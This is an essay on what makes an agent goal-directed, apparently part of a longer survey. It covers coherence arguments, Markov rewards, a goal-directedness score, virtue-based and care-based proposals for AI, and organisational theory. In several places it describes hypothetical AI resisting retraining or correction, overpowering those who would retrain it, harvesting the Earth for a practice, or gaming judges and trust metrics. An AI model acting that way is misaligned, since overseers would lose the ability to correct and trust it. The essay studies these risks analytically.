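One reply to Shah proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test. A one-line program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot at least as accurately as a far longer program that simulates the world, works out the effects of each possible movement and picks the one that scores best under U. For most people, a strong chess program passes, because they can predict a good deal of what it does by assuming that its goal is to win.

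Shah himself expects an agent that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. The test of efficient prediction is a weaker argument about danger, because its result depends partly on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop's behaviour best by supposing that it wants things, but that is no reason to fear the laptop.

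A simple utility function can describe an agent that maintains a condition. Let N be the number of steps in the coming year that the water tank spends outside levels 1 to 5, and let the operator's utility be −N. This function is short, mentions only the tank, and counts against many possible actions, such as pumping when the tank is at level 5, so it can't be dismissed as a product of Shah's recipe. But other short descriptions also fit the operator, so this one still has to predict and explain the operator's behavior better than they do.

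| Situation | Follows the rule "pump at 3 or lower" | Minimises the expected number of bad steps | Minimises the longest possible lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, usual demand of 1 to 3 units | Pumps | Pumps | Pumps |
| Level 3, demand known to have dropped to 0 or 1 | Pumps | Doesn't pump | Doesn't pump |
| Two bad steps for certain, or an even chance of none or three | No prediction | Takes the gamble | Takes the certain two |

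On ordinary days the three descriptions predict the same actions, so an observer could watch for years without learning which is right. If half the village goes on holiday, pumping at level 3 takes the tank to level 6 whenever nobody uses any water. An operator who knows about the holiday and no longer pumps at level 3 gives some evidence of choosing by outcomes, though it is not conclusive, because the rule might have included a clause for holidays. But every extra clause makes the rule longer, and if the operator handles enough new situations, −N becomes the shorter description. If the operator keeps pumping until the tank overflows, calling this a poor attempt to maximise −N explains nothing that the rule does not already explain.

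Testing a utility function against counterfactual behaviour, meaning what an agent would do in other situations, gives the function some content. An observer who proposes −N as the agent's utility function in advance can turn out to be wrong. No such test can refute Shah's recipe, because the recipe builds its function from whatever the agent would do after every history.

A good explanation can also differ from a good prediction. An engineer might have used −N to work out that the pump should run at level 3 or lower, and then given the operator only that rule. −N then explains why the limit is 3 and not 2, although the operator never thinks about it. The purpose belongs to the engineer, and it will not help the operator when demand changes.

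### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that an agent could be coherent without having goals, but thinks logical possibility is the wrong test. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely.

She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change its preferences, and its behaviour will probably change with them.

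Designers, competition and training can all apply the same pressure from outside. If a reinforcement learning agent's reward depends on outcomes, spending resources to end up where it started reduces its reward, so training tends to remove the habit. This is a good argument, but it relies on a premise about how developers train their agents, which the original argument lacked.

Grace expects agents under this pressure to become more goal-directed, because conflicting aims waste effort. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and says it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

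Another of her hypotheses seems more important for an agent that maintains a condition. She expects a reformed agent to resemble what it was before, with fewer conflicts. An estate agent that heats a flat every morning and sends someone to open the windows every afternoon would settle on one or the other. This process gives it no reason to start caring about temperatures in other towns, or to want 25 degrees because 20 was good. Coherence makes it maintain the condition more efficiently. If it already chose by forecasts, it will do so more effectively, which may be good or bad.

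### Aims that a step-by-step reward cannot express

A designer can split −N into a reward of −1 for each step outside the band. Such a reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In 2021 the computer scientist David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, although reinforcement learning researchers have often assumed that a Markov reward can express any aim.

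The estate agent can check the boilers in winter, in summer, in both seasons or in neither. The landlord considers one check a year enough, and wants the agent to treat the first three policies as equally good and the fourth as worse. Suppose the state records only the season. Let w be the total value the agent gains by checking every winter instead of skipping, and s the same for summer. Compared with never checking, the first three policies are worth w, s and w + s. If these are equal, then w and s are both zero, so never checking is just as good as the rest, which contradicts the landlord's preference.

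The designer could reward every check. All three acceptable policies would then receive more reward than the fourth, but the agent would prefer two checks to one, even though one is enough.

Even that compromise is impossible for some aims. Suppose the landlord will accept either of two contractors as long as the same one does both the winter and summer checks. Two policies are then acceptable, and the two that switch contractors between seasons are not. Taken together, each pair of policies uses each contractor once in each season, so the two pairs have the same total value under any Markov reward. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have a higher value than both of the unacceptable ones.

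Adding memory to the state solves both problems. If the state records what the agent did last season, the designer can give −1 for a second skip in a row or for a change of contractor. Caps on the total length of lapses also require memory in the state. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later found similar limits for attitudes to risk and for some aims with several objectives. Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to capture them.

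These results show that whether a reward can express maintenance depends on how much of the past the designer includes in the state. But if the state records the entire history, a reward can express any behaviour, including twitching. The more behaviours rewards can express, the less we learn about an agent by finding a reward that fits it.

### Scoring a maintainer for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts an agent's actions, rather than whether some utility function fits them. For each level of success an agent could have at a given utility function, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the agent except its aim and its competence. It then selects the policy that best predicts what the agent does. The score is the average logarithm of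 the probability this policy gave to the agent's actions, minus the same average for blind guessing.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

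A maintainer can get the highest possible score with this method. If the acceptable band is levels 1 to 5, the tank's operator has exactly one safe action at each level. Suppose each possible demand has some chance of occurring and the operator always takes the safe action. Then −N predicts every choice, and the operator scores 0.69 per step, or about 6.9 over ten steps, the maximum for ten choices between two actions.

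The score drops if the operator's job gets easier. With levels 1 to 6, pumping and not pumping are both safe at level 4, so −N barely helps predict what the operator will do there, and those steps add close to zero to the score. In a tank with a very wide band, most steps are like this, so the operator may keep the level acceptable just as reliably but score much lower. The same problem arises for a mouse crossing an open field by any of a hundred equally short routes, but it affects maintainers more because a good maintainer tries to stay in situations where nothing is urgent.

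As with the estate agent, the score does not distinguish an operator who follows a rule from one who forecasts. An agent that does as badly as possible can also score as highly as a successful one, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest putting a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

If the observer has no utility function in mind, the method can search a family of them, and the score then depends heavily on the family. If the family contained one of Shah's functions for every policy, any agent that acts predictably, including the twitching robot, would get a perfect score.

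### Maintenance as the basic case

Participants in the coherence debate treat optimisation as the standard case and ask whether other agents fit it. Some theoretical biologists start instead from organisms that keep themselves alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", where viability is a system's ability to go on existing. A system is goal-directed in their sense if its own organisation steers it towards states and processes that keep it going, and compensates for disturbances that threaten those states and processes. The definition covers reaching such states as well as maintaining them, so it includes a hungry animal's search for food, because food helps keep the animal alive.

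This standard excludes anything whose goal comes from outside and anything that merely settles into equilibrium. A bacterium counts as goal-directed, but a marble in a bowl, the parcel robot and the estate agent do not. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because people want it at that temperature, and if the room freezes, the thermostat is no worse off. A cell that fails to maintain its membrane stops existing, so the difference between success and failure is part of how the cell works.

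López-Díaz and Gershenson place Ashby among the theorists who identified agency with goal-directedness or self-stabilisation. They think this tradition was right to stress viability but too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable ways. To tell these cases apart, they propose interrupting a structure that a system depends on and seeing whether the system rebuilds it. They also propose an index that measures what share of the links between sensing and acting that a system needs, weighted by importance, both work and depend on the system itself for their upkeep. A software agent with ten equally important links, of which it maintains two, would score 0.2. These are proposals for experiments, and they do not treat any one measure as enough.

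The view has some appeal as an explanation of why agents pursue end states. Animals look for food, water and shelter because they have to keep their bodies within certain limits, so their end-state goals seem to be part of a longer process of maintenance. But some purposeful behaviour does not fit this account. Pacific salmon swim hundreds of miles upriver to spawn and then die. The journey does nothing for their own survival, but it would be odd to conclude that it therefore has no goal. A defender could say that the salmon maintains its lineage, but then the goal belongs to the lineage rather than to the individual salmon.

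This definition also does not settle the argument about capable AI systems, because it concerns whose standard an agent's success depends on, whereas the argument from coherence concerns how the agent chooses. An agent could forecast the next twenty years in detail for a landlord's benefit without being goal-directed in the biologists' sense. It would come closer if it started to look after its own servers, electricity and budget.

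## Acting well within an ongoing practice

Getting a parcel into the flat and keeping a water level acceptable are purposes that can be met no matter who or what brings about the result. Other purposes are about the activity itself. A violinist wants to play well, and a friend wants to be a good friend. Neither is trying to reach a state that would finish the job, and it would be odd to say that either is keeping a quantity within limits. Philosophers have discussed purposes of this kind since Aristotle, and some writers on AI now argue that they are a better model for artificial agents than goals are.

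### Activities that are complete at every moment

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Metaphysics* used verb tenses to distinguish two kinds of doing. Someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone who is thinking has already thought, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it. He called building a "movement" and seeing an "actuality". A movement is directed at an end it has not yet reached, so it is incomplete while it goes on and stops when it reaches that end, as slimming stops when the person is thin. An actuality, such as seeing or living well, already contains its end.

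The test is hard to apply to walking, which Aristotle lists as a movement even though someone who is walking has already walked. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) follows a reading on which Aristotle means walking from one place to another, and restates the distinction in modern terms. A *telic* activity, such as walking home or proving a theorem, has a built-in endpoint. *Atelic* activities, such as going for walks or spending time with friends, have none, so people can stop doing them, and eventually will, but can't complete them.

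An activity can also go on forever and still be telic. Setiya counts listing all the prime numbers as telic because it aims at a completion that nobody can reach. A computer given that task would always be short of its goal, whereas a person out for a stroll has no completion to fall short of.

Setiya uses the distinction to explain a kind of midlife crisis. People who live for projects spend their days finishing, and so getting rid of, the things that give their lives meaning, which he compares to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. His remedy is to value atelic activities more. This need not mean doing different things because, as a review of his later book *Midlife* points out, telic activities usually have atelic counterparts. Someone writing a philosophy book, for example, is also thinking about philosophy. An observer might not learn which of the two the writer cares about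 until somebody offers to finish the book for her, an offer she would be more likely to accept if she cared only about getting it written.

Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day* (2021), objects that purely atelic activities are not enough for a meaningful life, which also requires success in projects aimed at the future. The objection matters for models of agents too, because a mathematician for whom every moment of thinking was already complete would have no reason to prefer a line of thought that leads to a result.

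### Practices and their standards

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a kind of activity that does look to the future. He called it a *practice*, a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People obtain goods that belong to the activity by trying to meet those standards, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. He counts chess and architecture as practices, but not noughts and crosses or bricklaying.

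The goods that belong to a practice are its *internal* goods. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives the example of tactical awareness that people can develop only by playing chess according to its standards. *External* goods, such as money and status, may come from chess but could also come from many other things. For a portrait painter, the internal goods include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter. So a practice can consist largely of telic work, as when a painter finishes one portrait after another without ever finishing painting.

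*MacIntyre on practices and education* (2015) discusses MacIntyre's example of a child learning chess. A child who plays only for sweets has a reason to cheat whenever nobody is looking, because winning by cheating earns as many sweets as winning fairly. Once the child wants what chess itself offers, the child gains nothing by cheating. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for winning is like the child who plays for sweets.

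Practices also need organisations to support them, such as chess clubs and universities. As Angier explains in the chapter "After Virtue" (2023), MacIntyre called these "institutions" and thought of them as structured around external goods. He held that practices could not resist the corrupting power of institutions without virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness.

Taking part in a practice is more than following its rules. In baseball, three strikes put the batter out, but as *Trying to Understand Practice* (2020) points out, the rules do not cover the techniques a pitcher might use to get them. A pitcher can follow every rule and still pitch badly. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, similarly distinguishes rules, which list what a system must not do, from norms, such as not asserting anything without enough evidence. No finite list of rules covers every situation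 in which that norm applies.

Acting well within a practice also differs from keeping a condition within a range. The operator of a village water tank has no reason to do better once the level is sure to stay acceptable, but a mathematician who aimed for four decent theorems a year and considered a fifth too many would have misunderstood mathematics. In a practice it also matters who acts, whereas a condition can hold without anyone acting. If the flats on a housing estate stay warm only because the winter is mild, nobody has been kind to the residents. Setiya similarly notes that health, which another philosopher counts among the ends that are never finished, is a state and not an activity.

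Aiming to improve something is closer to a practice, but it relies on a fixed measure, whereas people who take part in a practice keep revising what they count as good.

### "Promote x x-ingly"

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) builds a model of AI agents on these ideas. Grietzer claims that rational people do not have goals, and that rational AIs should not either. On his account, people act rationally when they fit their actions to practices, which are networks of actions, dispositions, resources and criteria that sustain and develop themselves. He calls this reasoning *eudaimonic*, after the Greek word for flourishing, and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, an artist promotes art artistically, and an honest person promotes honesty honestly.

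Grietzer argues that a mathematician aims to take part excellently in an open-ended practice, which includes caring about how the practice continues. This is meant to explain what her reasoning contributes to a good life. If the reasoning mattered only as an exercise of reason, mathematics would be a ritual, and it would be hard to see why mathematicians care about making progress. Valuing the reasoning only for its results would place the good of mathematics outside doing mathematics, and it is unclear what else that good could be.

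His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of what makes mathematics good. Tao accepts narrower qualities such as rigour and elegance, but thinks the best work is also part of a larger story and leads to more good work. He notices that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to produce mathematics that is good in others, and tentatively suggests there may be one quality behind them all.

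Grietzer argues that if excellence in the larger sense reliably produces all the smaller excellences, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, that is evidence that mathematicians are responding to something real. By contrast, he says, consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, typically see the proofs and theorems as what matters and a feel for the larger story as a good way of getting more of them, because counting the whole as well as the parts looks like counting twice.

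The inference seems too permissive. Wealth also tends to produce more wealth, along with comfort, health and free time, but few people conclude that it is worth having for its own sake. Grietzer can fairly reply that he offers only necessary conditions, but then something else has to explain why mathematics qualifies and wealth doesn't.

The formula doesn't work for every x. Grietzer's *material efficacy condition* requires that, among actions of the relevant kind, those that are best by the standard of x are also roughly the best at bringing about more x later. For example, if a mathematician wants mathematics to flourish and limits herself to doing mathematics, she usually can't do better than to do it excellently. Grietzer allows for freak exceptions, such as a billionaire promising $100 billion to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand.

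A healthy practice therefore resembles a maintainable set, because excellent action leaves people able to act excellently again. But a maintainable set is guaranteed to withstand every disturbance, while Grietzer claims only that excellent action tends to have this effect in normal circumstances. His funding proposal, *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, gives promoting peace peacefully as another example, but some values may lack even this tendency, since a country with an aggressive neighbour may have no peaceful way to keep the peace.

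The formula is appealing partly because it protects people from their own mistakes. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that a community of scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud. For example, a scientist who is certain of a theory might fake some data to spread it sooner. If scientists promote their theories only by doing good science, a false theory has to pass other scientists' tests.

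### A decision rule with two caps

In mathematics, the subject itself limits which actions count. People can be kind or honest while doing anything at all, so Grietzer calls these *adverbial* practices and gives them an explicit decision rule. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected total x-ness of the agent's later actions, given a),

where f and g both have limits and those of g are tighter.

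Suppose x is kindness, f ranges from 0 to 10, and g ranges from 0 to 3. A tenant has asked the agent that looks after his housing estate for help with a benefits claim.

| Action | Kindness now (up to 10) | Later kindness (up to 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form for him | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Go through the form with him, and learn what tenants find hard about it | 8 | 2.5 | **10.5** |
| Bully him into moving out, to have more time for the other tenants | 2 | 3 | 5 |

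The agent gives up one point of kindness now to become better at kindness. It does not bully the tenant, however much later kindness that would make possible, because later kindness can score at most 3. With these limits, the agent never chooses an action that is more than 3 points less kind than an available alternative.

The lower limit of g matters too. If g ran from −3 to 3, the future could make up for a gap of up to 6 points. Bullying the tenant, at 2 + 3 = 5, would then beat a kind action at 7 − 3 = 4.

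The cap on g also limits how much the agent cares about scale. Suppose F units of later kindness score 3F/(F + 100). Then 900 units score 2.7 and 9,900 units score 2.97, so the agent would give up at most 0.27 points of kindness today for eleven times as much kindness later. This makes the rule safer than maximising kindness over a lifetime, because gaining vast influence by underhand means would add very little to the agent's score. But when two actions are equally kind today, even a tiny gain in later kindness decides between them, so the agent still has some reason to seek influence.

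The rule has some gaps. It does not forbid cruelty, since the agent will bully the tenant if no other option scores more than 4.5. It also limits each action separately, so an agent might do a good deal of harm through a hundred slightly unkind steps, each scoring 7 + 3 against a kinder alternative at 9 + 0.5. And g counts only the agent's own later kindness. Grietzer suggests in a note that a richer version would add a third score for everyone else's. Without it, encouraging other people to be kind counts only as far as it is kind in itself or makes the agent kinder.

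### Whether the agent still has a goal

V is a utility function, and Grietzer presents the rule as a rule for expected utility. He also grants that any policy can be rewritten in this form, as Rohin Shah's twitching robot illustrates. So he can't mean that no utility function describes a rational person.

Grietzer's denial is narrower. Roughly, he calls an agent consequentialist if the value it gives to a whole history depends very little on whether the agent itself performed a particular action, holding the rest of the history constant. Suppose two histories contain the same amount of later honesty, but in one of them the agent lied to bring it about. An agent that only maximises later honesty rates the two equally. Under Grietzer's rule, their values could differ by 6 points. An observer could test for this difference by giving the agent a chance to tell a lie that would make it more honest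 in the long run.

Even so, "rational people don't have goals" overstates the result. An agent that follows the rule still prefers some histories and works to bring them about, which counts as having a goal under van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition. The g term is an ordinary score for outcomes, and the rule only limits what the agent will do to achieve them.

Another reason Grietzer resists the language of maximisation is that he thinks quantities such as total philosophical excellence lose their meaning outside the practice. If Aristotle's philosophy is the greatest ever written, a maximiser has to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. Someone trying to do good philosophy never faces that question, because she only compares ways philosophy might continue from here. This argument is persuasive for philosophy but less so for kindness, because g needs an expected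 total and kindness has no domain to determine where that total stops.

### Where a practice ends

An AI devoted to mathematics would need computers, and Grietzer asks what would stop it from harvesting the Earth to build more of them. If it promotes mathematics only by mathematical means, the answer depends on what counts as doing mathematics. Picking up a pen presumably counts, but it is less clear whether taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines does. For an AI, the comparable actions range from opening a programming console, to searching for papers, to taking over the planet.

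Grietzer thinks these questions have answers, because a practice has a natural unity that separates what happens inside it from outside help. Outside help belongs to *support practices*, which have their own standards. A couples' therapist, for example, works on a relationship without being part of it, and can do so well or badly. He thinks the theory of AI alignment should mainly be about how to support human practices well.

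But he admits that this only moves the problem. An AI therapist on Mars could treat its clients impeccably while harvesting the Earth to become a better therapist. He answers that an agent should go about every practice kindly, honestly, carefully and peacefully, which rules out harvesting the Earth because nobody could do that kindly.

That seems right, but the argument now relies on kindness, rather than the natural boundary of mathematics, to rule out the takeover. The evidence from Tao concerns mathematics, where excellent work plausibly does produce more excellent work. For kindness, Grietzer needs the agent to nearly always have an option that is both very kind and very good at promoting kindness. He gives reasons to hope that it does, but they are much weaker evidence than a mathematician's experience of mathematics.

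### Training an agent to act x-ingly

Grietzer's safety argument is mostly about qualities such as transparency and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). If a designer makes corrigibility a goal for the AI to maximise over its lifetime, the AI has a reason to overpower anyone who might retrain it to be less corrigible. If the designer makes corrigibility a rule instead, a clever AI may find a way around it. An AI that practises corrigibility would try to stay open to correction, but only by means that are themselves open to correction.

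He also expects practices to survive training better than goals do. In his example, a government sets up secret police to kill opponents of democracy, and gives them more money whenever they report finding one. The police may grow until they distort the government's aims. By contrast, a government that promotes democracy democratically strengthens the habits it wants to keep. The same could be true of the processes inside an AI, but only if the efficacy condition is met. Training reinforces whatever works, so if slightly dishonest actions work better, it will reinforce those.

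Somebody also has to judge how x-like each action is. Grietzer proposes rewarding x-like actions, with a total reward that levels off, and using a reward model, most likely based on a language model, as the first judge. He lists what x must be like for this to work:

- Reinforcing x-like actions in familiar situations has to make the agent act x-ingly in new ones.
- Acting x-ingly has to build up the means for more of it. An actor could become President of the United States and then use the fame to get good parts, but she could also start in a regional theatre and earn better parts by acting well.
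- The agent must always be able to become more capable without becoming less x-like, as a kind engineering manager can keep learning methods that are both kind and effective.
- The trained model has to provide the basis for a better judge, in the opinion of human experts, so that developers can repeat the process.

The last of these is the most worrying. If the first judge mistakes politeness for kindness, the model will learn to be polite, and a judge based on that model may make the same mistake. Human experts are supposed to notice this, but they would be assessing a judge built from a model trained to impress judges. Mathematics is easier because a computer can check a formal proof, though it can't check whether the theorem is worth proving.

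Sarma would reject the whole project. Sarma's argument concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to prefer. This training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number, so the system can trade any of them for the others. Sarma argues that being governed by norms requires boundaries that the system never trades away and a mechanism that stops it when it is about to cross one. Grietzer's rule would also fail this standard, because it lets a gain in later kindness make up for a loss of kindness now.

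The standard may be too strict, since kind people often make trades like that. Sarma also treats everything a trained system does as maximisation because its training maximised a score. This doesn't follow, since natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people still use contraception.

### Aligning AI to virtues

In *Aligning to Virtues*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo arrives at a similar proposal by asking which values would cause the fewest fights over power. An AI that pursues outcomes has an incentive to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who want other outcomes or don't trust it. An AI with fixed principles is safer but rigid, and people will fight over who chooses the principles. An obedient AI will do terrible things for the wrong user, so people will fight over who controls it. Ngo would prefer politicians with integrity, honour, kindness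 and a sense of duty to politicians of any of these three kinds, and he suggests that AIs should have virtues too, though perhaps not the same ones.

He sees virtues as flexible versions of rules. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. He also thinks people agree more about which politicians have which virtues than about which ones do good. Unlike Grietzer, he offers no decision rule and no test of which qualities can sustain themselves, and he presents the post as an outline of work to come.

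Commenters on the post doubt that the agreement goes very deep. People may all admire duty and kindness but disagree about what the duty is to and whom to be kind to. One commenter asks whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that is perfectly honest and fair but doesn't think hard about consequences. Another replies that a cold calculator whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane. Both examples are caricatures. Being conscientious in that job mostly means thinking constantly about crashes. A virtue can therefore include a concern for outcomes, much as g does in Grietzer's rule, but designers still have to decide how much weight to give them.

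Most contentiously, Ngo expects a virtuous AI to keep its values when somebody tries to train it to do harm, and thinks companies might then be able to release models that are hard to misuse even after fine-tuning. But an AI that can resist bad training can probably resist good training too. If its developers gave it a slightly wrong idea of honour, it might defend that idea just as stubbornly. Grietzer avoids some of this danger by making corrigibility one of the virtues, although an AI would then need to judge when accepting correction conflicts with the other virtues.

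Ngo accepts that virtues give AIs more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked, but he replies that this will become increasingly true of AIs in general, so developers may as well plan for it. That may be so, but if an AI is hard to retrain, its developers especially need to know before release whether they got its virtues right.

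## Maintaining relationships and community wellbeing

The people who look after a community usually work for an organisation, such as a council or a housing association. Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer and administrator who wrote about organisations from the 1950s, thought that people in organisations mostly regulate relationships over time, such as the relationship between a landlord and its tenants, or between what a council spends and what it collects. They do this by applying standards, and doing so changes the standards. He thought the common account of organisations as pursuing goals left out most of this work.

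According to the Systems Thinking Alliance, Vickers called the goal-seeking model of management "poverty-stricken". *The Art of Judgement* (2013), a blogger's notes on a chapter of his book, reports one of his reasons, which is that if life consisted only of seeking goals, people would always be dissatisfied except for the brief moment when they reached one. This proves little about organisations, since an organisation could pursue goals and leave its staff dissatisfied. Vickers's example of a local authority makes a better case, because the authority has to keep the streets clean and the budget balanced every year and never finishes doing so.

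### How an appreciative system works

Vickers called his alternative an *appreciative system*, using "appreciation" to mean sizing up a situation. Suppose noise from one block's courtyard on a housing estate annoys residents of another block.

1. Out of everything happening on the estate, the manager picks out the noise and the complaints as worth her attention. Vickers called this a reality judgement.
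2. She compares the situation with a standard. Three complaints a month may be normal, but thirty mean that the blocks are falling out. This is a value judgement.
3. She looks for something that would make the relationship acceptable again, such as closing the courtyard at ten. This is an instrumental judgement.
4. The residents live with the new arrangement, argue about it and get used to it, which changes what they notice and what they will put up with. A year later, five complaints may seem like a lot.

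The first three steps resemble a thermostat comparing the room's temperature with a set point. The fourth has no equivalent in a thermostat, because heating a room doesn't change the set point.

The standards, which Vickers described as "what we expect or desire or think right or acceptable", also help to determine what a relationship is, according to a passage Belshaw quotes in *TB872*, a set of course notes. A nod on the stairs is enough to keep neighbours on good terms if they expect no more, but it may be a snub if they used to mind each other's children. Someone who only counted nods would miss this difference. In a 1978 interview for the Open University, Vickers said that to understand human systems we need the experience of the people taking part as much as the observations of outsiders.

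He also thought that most policy is about avoiding threats, rather than holding to norms or seeking goals. The threat is often a threshold beyond which a system changes rapidly and irreversibly. Crossing it is close to leaving the maintainable set in planning, except that a council has no model to compute the threshold.

### Checkland and the limits of objectives

*Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland, 2000) describes how a group at Lancaster University came to similar conclusions after trying the goal-seeking model. The group started from the work of Herbert Simon, who saw managing as making decisions in pursuit of goals. From 1969 its members went into organisations as systems engineers, expecting to name a system's objectives and then design the system to meet them. But they struggled to establish what the system and its objectives were, and this difficulty was usually why people saw the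 situation as a problem.

Checkland gives the example of the European Common Agricultural Policy, which had three equally important objectives: to make farming more productive, protect farming jobs and serve consumers as well as possible. Progress on any one came at the expense of the other two. Checkland concedes that one could describe the objective as constantly maintaining and adjusting a politically acceptable balance between the three, but he thinks that description would not help an engineer much. The balance is a maintained condition with no specified tolerance band.

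The purpose of a project can also depend on who is looking at it. When a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked how to improve the Concorde project, the group modelled it as an engineering project. Checkland later thought a political model might have been at least as useful, because Britain was trying to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle treated the aircraft as a test of Britain's sincerity.

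The group's eventual method, soft systems methodology, has people build several models of purposeful activity, each from a stated point of view, and use them to question the situation. They act once they reach an *accommodation*, a course of action that people with different interests can live with. It is hard to say how much the group's experience counts against Simon. Checkland wrote in 1972 that nobody can prove such a method useful, since an improvised approach might have done better, and that a failure may be the user's fault. The group's earlier failures with systems engineering may likewise have been due to how the group used it.

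Checkland kept the goal-seeking model, but treated seeking a well-defined goal as an occasional case of purposeful action. His *Systems theory and management thinking* (1994) credits Vickers's ideas and soft systems methodology with addressing how organisations maintain relationships, and concludes that they "enrich rather than replace" goal-seeking models. *Vickers' concept of 'relationship-maintenance' as an alternative to 'goal-seeking' models of organisation* (2005) similarly calls goal-seeking undeniably useful but very narrow, and traces the difference between the two models to how each treats control. It seems right to keep both models. The manager can plan in the ordinary way to get a lock fitted to the courtyard gate by Friday, and Vickers's model adds an explanation of where that goal came from.

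Goal-based accounts can accommodate some of this. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that workplace AI systems should keep a lasting record of what people are trying to achieve, because agents drift from their original objectives and users have to keep explaining themselves. They define goals as mental representations of desired future states, but they expect people to refine, reorder and abandon their goals, so the record has to change continuously. Such a record serves many of the same purposes as Vickers's standards. But "stay on good terms with the next block" still fits their definition awkwardly, because when relations are already good, the desired future state is the present one.

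### Local stewards for AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a social care researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed a version of this approach for AI. They base it on care ethics, which starts from relationships and people's needs instead of outcomes or universal rules. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into phases, and Tang turns four of them into a feedback loop in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. An AI system should notice needs, commit itself to meeting them, act competently, and then find out from the people it helped whether it did any good. The people receiving the care decide what counts as an error.

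Two further principles cover cooperation among many people and AI systems. In the last, Tang proposes AI stewards modelled on *kami*, the local spirits of Japanese Shinto. A river's kami wants the river to thrive and has no ambition to run the forest. Tang doesn't expect software to limit itself this way by nature, so its designers and community have to set the limits. These include caps on resources, timers that end the steward's mandate, agreements not to expand, and a fresh democratic decision before any change in its scope. Whether a capable agent would let its timer run out depends on its shutdown incentives. Problems go to the most local steward that can solve them, and stewards follow shared rules when their territories overlap.

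One argument against having AI maximise a number is its speed. In the Institute for Ethics in AI podcast *6-Pack of Care* (2025), Tang compares people to a garden and AI to a gardener working thousands of times faster than the plants grow. At that speed, an AI pursuing a slightly wrong outcome can do a lot of damage before anybody notices. Outcomes can also be misleading. A chatbot may produce plenty of supportive words, and its users may report feeling better, but neither measure distinguishes care from dependence or flattery.

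Tang and Green would judge systems by "relational health" instead, but this doesn't avoid goals altogether. Tang concedes on the podcast that if something has to be optimised, it should be "civic muscle", people's ability to act together and shape their future. The project's web page, Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI*, calls relational health "a goal to strive for". Judging a system by relational health also requires some way to measure it. One of Tang's rules of thumb is to measure "trust-under-loss", presumably meaning whether people who lose a decision still trust the process. That is reasonable to measure, but an AI could maximise it too, for example by persuading the losers that they had won.

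### What people have tried so far

Most of the working examples are tools for public deliberation. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis, an online tool, in a dispute over Uber. Participants could agree or disagree with one another's statements but could not reply to them. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that appealed to several groups. According to Tang, within three weeks the process produced a set of principles that then became law.

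Taiwan later used public deliberation to address investment scams that used fake videos of famous people. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to help set the agenda. Then 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, deliberated at 44 online tables, while AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. The final package won more than 85% support across parties, and parliament passed the amendments within months. In California, a ten-week deliberation among more than 1,400 state employees produced over 2,600 ideas for making government more efficient.

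These are Tang's own figures, with no comparison group. Tang also reports that public trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020, but says deliberation was only one cause. Green's example from social care relied even less on AI. Care users, care providers, policymakers and technology companies worked out together what responsible use of AI in care would mean, and the companies wrote a pledge based on the result. Green says on the Institute for Ethics in AI's podcast that this happened mostly without AI.

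The stewards are largely a proposal. The closest existing example is ROOST, a project that lets online platforms train local AI systems to detect images of child sexual abuse. Tang calls these narrow systems kami, but detecting illegal images is a much simpler job than looking after a community's relationships. The deliberation tools show that software can help people find out what they agree on, but not whether an AI could maintain that agreement for years or whether the AI's limits would last.

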